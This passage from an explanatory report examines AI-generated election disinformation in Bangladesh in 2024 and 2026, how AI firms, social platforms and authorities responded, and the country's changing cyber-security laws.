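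The 97 posts drew 1.6 million likes, comments and shares in their first 24 hours. One pro-Jamaat page, Uttarbanga Television, accounted for about 64 per cent of these with 14 videos, while all the pro-Awami League posts together drew 11,800. Many of the comments seemed to come from bots. None of the accounts was an official party account, and the reporters assigned each to a camp by reading its 30 most recent posts.

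The newspaper ran its 97 items through DeepFake-O-Meter, a free detector, which rated 91 of them at least 88 per cent likely to be AI-made. One image scored only 31 per cent, although the reporters were sure it was synthetic. The reporters had already picked out all these posts as AI-made, so the scores don't measure how often the tool would wrongly flag a genuine Bangladeshi video. That limits any comparison with the record Diya and Gregory described, which looks worse.

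Dismislab fact-checkers Abrar and Islam looked at accounts that regularly posted such material. In *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*, they counted over 800 AI-made videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok in the first 15 days of January, including copies of the same video on different platforms. Many showed people who don't exist, such as an old man in a market promising to vote for the BNP, or a policewoman praising Jamaat. Like BD Politico's newsreader, these invented people are not, strictly speaking, deepfakes.

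AI newsreaders were also still in use. In a reel posted on 10 January 2026, one claimed that the United States was doing everything it could to return the Awami League to power. BD Politico's earlier clip had portrayed the United States as the party's enemy.

The 2026 result gives little reason to think that AI fakes decided the election. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh's 2026 election* (2026) describes a study of 72 AI fakes that fact-checkers examined between December and February. Of these, 47 targeted the BNP, which won by a landslide. Pro-Jamaat pages had by far the most engagement in The Daily Star's sample, but Jamaat lost. The fakes may still have changed some votes.

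Tarique Rahman remained a target after he became prime minister. In March 2026, state-backed fact-checkers debunked a video in which he appeared to say that the country needed Sheikh Hasina again, according to BSS's *AI-generated video falsely attributing remarks to PM Tarique Rahman identified* (2026).

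## How did the AI companies, the platforms and the authorities respond?

Parkin contacted AI companies, social media platforms and Bangladesh's internet regulator before his article appeared in December 2023. D-ID said it was blocking one user, and Meta took down one video. HeyGen, X and the regulator did not reply. Meta and TikTok announced much larger removals in May 2024, more than four months after the vote.

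### HeyGen and D-ID

D-ID told Parkin it was "taking measures to block the user" who had made the video of Rashed Iqbal Khan, for breaching its terms of use. The video was about four months old by then and carried D-ID's watermark, so anyone who saw it could have alerted the company. Nobody seems to have reported whether anyone did, or whether D-ID blocked the user.

Since at least October 2021, D-ID had promised not to "knowingly license" its platform to political parties. In the same document, its *Pledge for the Ethical Use of Synthetic Media* (2021), the company also said it would audit material at random and try to write ethical-use clauses into its contracts so it could suspend offenders. The ban applied only to parties, so an individual supporter could still subscribe.

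That ban has since disappeared from D-ID's website. The version there, D-ID's *Pledge for the ethical use of synthetic media* (2024), is dated January 2024 and commits the company to "strive to ensure" that nobody uses its services for fake news. The date is doubtful, because a PDF of D-ID's *Pledge for the Ethical Use of Synthetic Media* (2024) from June 2024 still contains the ban. D-ID may have edited the web page later without changing the date, or left two versions in circulation. The newer wording is more relevant to Khan's video because it applies to any user, but it no longer bars political parties.

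HeyGen's rules at the time of the "Edward" clip are harder to establish. An undated help page, *The Ethical Use Of Synthetic Media*, bans violence, hate speech, illegal activity, fraud and copyright infringement, but doesn't mention politics or disinformation. If those were the rules in September 2023, BD Politico may not have broken any of them, unless HeyGen counted a fake bulletin as fraud.

HeyGen's current rules forbid such a clip. Its *Content Moderation Policy* (2024), in force since 25 July 2024, bans false claims about elections and, separately, any content about political matters, true or false. According to HeyGen's *Built with security, ethics, and safety at its core*, software scans material as customers upload or generate it, and moderators review what the software flags. Neither document gives the number of political videos HeyGen has stopped.

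The company's ban on politics also fits poorly with the "AI News Anchor" it advertises, since so much news is political. Synthesia's 2023 ban on all news-style videos should be easier to enforce, because a moderator can recognise a news desk without understanding the script.

HeyGen, D-ID and Synthesia did not join the technology industry's accord on election deepfakes, which companies announced on 16 February 2024, almost six weeks after Bangladesh voted. The 27 signatories listed in the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* include Meta, TikTok, X and Anthropic. They also include Microsoft and ElevenLabs, which HeyGen now lists as its text-to-speech suppliers.

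Signing the accord would probably not have obliged HeyGen to act on a clip like BD Politico's. Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) is voluntary and excludes models intended mainly for business customers. It applies to fakes of candidates, election officials and other key figures, and to false information about when, where and how to vote. That would clearly include the false withdrawal of Abdullah Nahid Nigar, but not an invented newsreader who accuses diplomats of meddling.

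### How Anthropic found a fake-news operation

AI companies can find political misuse without a journalist asking about it. In September 2026 Anthropic described an operation, labelled GTG-54006, in which one person in Bangladesh's Gaibandha District used 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake Bengali news. The material promoted the Awami League and attacked the BNP, Jamaat-e-Islami and student protest leaders. It included at least 1,500 headlines, 300 invented stories and 1,500 image prompts. The operator intended it for Facebook, YouTube and TikTok livestreams aimed at rural Awami League supporters with limited literacy, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

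Anthropic found the operation through its own investigations, banned the accounts and shared indicators with the platforms. It found no proof that the Awami League had directed or funded the work. It saw matching videos on several Bangladeshi channels but no evidence that the content had reached a wider audience. Nothing published links this operator to the fake of Nigar, though her constituency is also in Gaibandha.

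HeyGen was in a similar position in 2023, because a customer has to give it the whole script before it can generate a video. It could presumably have looked up which account had submitted a script about American diplomats for "Edward". But Anthropic published its case three years later, when companies had had much longer to prepare for political misuse. Anthropic also caught the operator only after at least 300 stories, and outsiders can't tell how many similar operations it has missed.

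### Meta, TikTok and X

AKM Wahiduzzaman, a BNP official, told the Financial Times that when the party asked for such videos to be removed, Meta's staff mostly "don't bother to reply". Meta did take down the fake of Tarique Rahman after the newspaper contacted it. The BNP may not have reported that particular video, and a party in a bitter contest has reason to complain, but the removal suggests that Meta could act quickly once someone got its attention.

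Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury of Digitally Right thought platforms gave more attention to countries that were more important markets. Complaints that Meta acted slowly in Bangladesh continued long after the election. In March 2026 Amnesty International warned that Meta's moderation delays there risked fuelling real-world violence. When Amnesty asked for a response, Meta said it couldn't provide one within the two weeks allowed.

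Global Voices reported that TikTok removed 2,358 accounts in a network that operated from Bangladesh and tried to manipulate Bengali-language discussion of the election. The network promoted a party that Global Voices doesn't name. TikTok didn't name the accounts, and according to The Boston Globe's *TikTok says it removed an influence campaign originating in China* (2024), it attributed none of the networks it disclosed that May to a government or private actor. Outsiders therefore can't check whether this network overlapped with the one that Meta linked to people associated with the Awami League and that was also active on TikTok.

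TikTok's *Strengthening our approach to countering influence attempts* (2024) lists 3,001 accounts removed from 15 influence operations in the first four months of 2024. The Bangladeshi network's 2,358 accounts seem to be part of that total. If so, they made up almost four in five of the accounts removed.

It is unclear whether TikTok removed a network of accounts from Bangladesh before or after polling day. TikTok's *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2024), which covers October to December 2023, lists no network from Bangladesh, but Adler's *TikTok Sheds Light On Murky World Of Social Media Manipulation* mentions one that appeared in the report TikTok released on 23 May. TikTok reports a removal only in the quarter when it finishes the whole process, including a later analysis, so it could have removed the accounts some time earlier.

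X, where BD Politico posted the "Edward" clip, has the weakest record. After Meta's takedown, Global Voices found that some of the accounts Meta had removed were still running on X under the same names. It doesn't list them, so it's unclear whether BD Politico's account was among them. Meta had published that account's address, so X had the information it needed to find it.

X had done more when it was called Twitter. According to the Australian think-tank ASPI, Twitter disclosed a Bangladeshi network of 15 accounts that had imitated independent news outlets and posted pro-government material around the 2018 election.

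### Would rules about adverts have helped?

In late 2023 Google and Meta announced rules on AI in political advertising. Google's *Updates to Political content policy (September 2023)* (2023) required election advertisers to disclose synthetic content that misrepresented real or realistic-looking people or events. The rule took effect in mid-November, but only in regions where Google requires election advertisers to verify themselves. Meta announced its own disclosure rule in November, and EU DisinfoLab (2023), a research group that compared the platforms' AI policies, expected it to take effect in 2024.

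Sabhanaz Rashid Diya of the Tech Global Institute told Parkin that such rules would do little in countries like Bangladesh, where adverts are a smaller part of political communication. She called the solutions "very western-centric".

Meta's figures support her. The network that included BD Politico spent about $60 on Facebook adverts, while about 3.4 million accounts followed its Pages. Even perfect enforcement of the disclosure rule would have affected only the posts promoted with that $60.

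Other campaigns for the Awami League did not need adverts either. Aman describes a network of 1,369 Facebook accounts that became active just before the election and posted more than 21,000 comments supporting the party on other people's pages. TikTok bans all political advertising, according to Digibangla Tech's *TikTok Launch In-App ‘Election Center’ in Bangladesh*, but it still had to remove 2,358 accounts.

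However, these figures don't show that Bangladesh is unusual. A covert network has reason to avoid adverts anywhere, since paying for them leaves a record. In the same report, Franklin and colleagues list no advertising for the Israeli network that targeted the United States and Canada, where political advertising is a huge business. Rules about adverts would have missed that network too. Also, Diya's claim is about open campaigning by parties and candidates, and the $60 spent by one covert network is weak evidence about that.

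A rule about ordinary posts would have been more relevant to the "Edward" clip. TikTok had such a rule by the 2026 election. It required labels on all AI-generated content and prohibited misleading AI content about political leaders. But in January 2026, Abrar and Islam faulted TikTok and other platforms for not enforcing their labelling rules.

### The Cyber Security Act

Bangladesh already had a law against false information online, the Cyber Security Act, which came into force in September 2023, the same month as BD Politico's clip. Amnesty International's *Repackaging Repression* (2024) identifies five "authoritarian speech offences" in the act, including spreading false or offensive information. Nobody seems to have reported a case under the act against BD Politico or the people who made the deepfakes of BNP politicians.

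The authorities had made heavy use of the Digital Security Act of 2018, which the 2023 act replaced. The Centre for Governance Studies, a Bangladeshi think-tank, counted 7,001 cases against 21,867 people, including 451 journalists, between October 2018 and September 2023. These totals alone don't prove that enforcement was selective, but ARTICLE 19 (2025), a free-expression organisation, reports that the government used the law to suppress dissent and target the political opposition. It adds that the 2023 act kept broad powers to arrest and search people, seize their property and block content with little oversight.

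Parkin wrote that a lack of regulation, or its selective enforcement, made the problem worse. Selective enforcement seems the better explanation here. Police could have investigated the fake of Rahman as false information, but they answered to a government that stood to gain from the fake. A stricter law enforced by the same police would probably have led to more cases against critics.

After Hasina's fall, an interim government under Muhammad Yunus set out to replace the act. Some versions of its draft mirrored the old laws, as Human Rights Watch (2025) and other organisations complained in a joint statement. The first public consultation had lasted three days. The government then repealed the act and issued the Cyber Security Ordinance, 2025 (also translated as the Cyber Protection Ordinance).

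### AI rules for the 2026 election

In mid-2025 Bangladesh still had no law aimed specifically at AI-made misinformation, and the Election Commission had issued no guidelines, according to Dhaka Tribune's *AI-generated videos stir political storm ahead of Bangladesh elections*. Qadaruddin Shishir, a leading fact-checker, proposed allowing positive AI campaign videos with a disclaimer and banning those that attacked rivals. This rule would have been simple to apply, but it would also have banned a lot of harmless satire.

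By January 2026 the main election law, the Representation of the People Order, prohibited parties, candidates and anyone acting on their behalf from using AI to create or share false or misleading content that deceives voters. Candidates also had to give the Election Commission details of their official social media accounts in advance, according to Global Voices' *The social media battlefield* (2026). These rules are easiest to apply to people who campaign openly. None of the accounts posting AI content in The Daily Star's sample officially belonged to a party, so the commission would first have had to find out who ran them and for whom.

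The chief election commissioner promised legal action in a televised address on 12 December 2025. More than a month later, Prothom Alo's *AI-generated videos spread disinformation online, authorities yet to act* found no report of action against anyone. The government had set up a hotline and four email addresses for complaints. On 14 January the army warned the public about AI-generated content that was damaging its image. Four days later, a fake video of a man in army uniform urging support for a party was still online, with more than a million views.

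Jamaat-e-Islami told the newspaper that it was the main target of AI attacks and that the commission's response was unsatisfactory, although its own supporters posted a lot of AI content. Abdul Alim, a former member of the country's electoral reform commission, asked what would happen if an AI video claimed that a candidate had withdrawn. This had already happened to Nigar and Beauty Begum two years earlier.

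Official campaigning began on 22 January, after Prothom Alo's article, so the commission may have done more in the last three weeks. France 24 reported that the authorities also created a special unit to curb false content before the vote.

### The new government's cyber law

The BNP, a main target of AI fakes under Hasina, has been responsible for the state's response to them since February 2026. In July the information minister told parliament that the government had launched two projects against deepfakes and other misuse of AI, though BSS's *Govt's launches two projects to tackle AI, deepfake threats* (2026) gives no details of either. That month the government announced a special panel of lawyers to deal with deepfakes and cyberbullying, according to BSS's *Govt to form special legal panel to combat deepfakes, cyberbullying* (2026).

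The cyber law has changed repeatedly under the new government. Parliament replaced the interim government's ordinance with a bill on 30 April. It approved an amendment on 30 June, according to BSS's *Cyber Security Amendment Bill, 2026 passed in JS* (2026). Further changes were under discussion in July. Chowdhury, quoted in Prothom Alo's *Cyber Security (Amended) Act*, was certain that the authorities would abuse them and feared a return to the days of the Digital Security Act.

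His fear looks reasonable. Four human rights organisations quoted in IANS's *Global human rights organisations urge Bangladesh to withdraw draft cyber law* (2026) said the draft does not clearly define terms such as "rumour", "misinformation" and "fake news". They also objected to long prison sentences and pre-trial detention for online expression.

The draft would let government agencies remove or block content that amounts to "humiliation", which includes acts that injure someone's dignity "with the intention of belittling, ridiculing or showing contempt", as quoted in IANS's *Rights body raises alarm over potential misuse of Bangladesh's proposed cyber law* (2026). This would probably cover both the fake of Khan giving the wrong age and an ordinary cartoon of a minister. Amnesty International called on the government to withdraw the draft on 23 November 2026. Three days later, in Access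 Now's *Supporting a progressive digital reform agenda for Bangladesh* (2026), a group of organisations appealed to the government to restore safeguards already removed from the country's digital laws.
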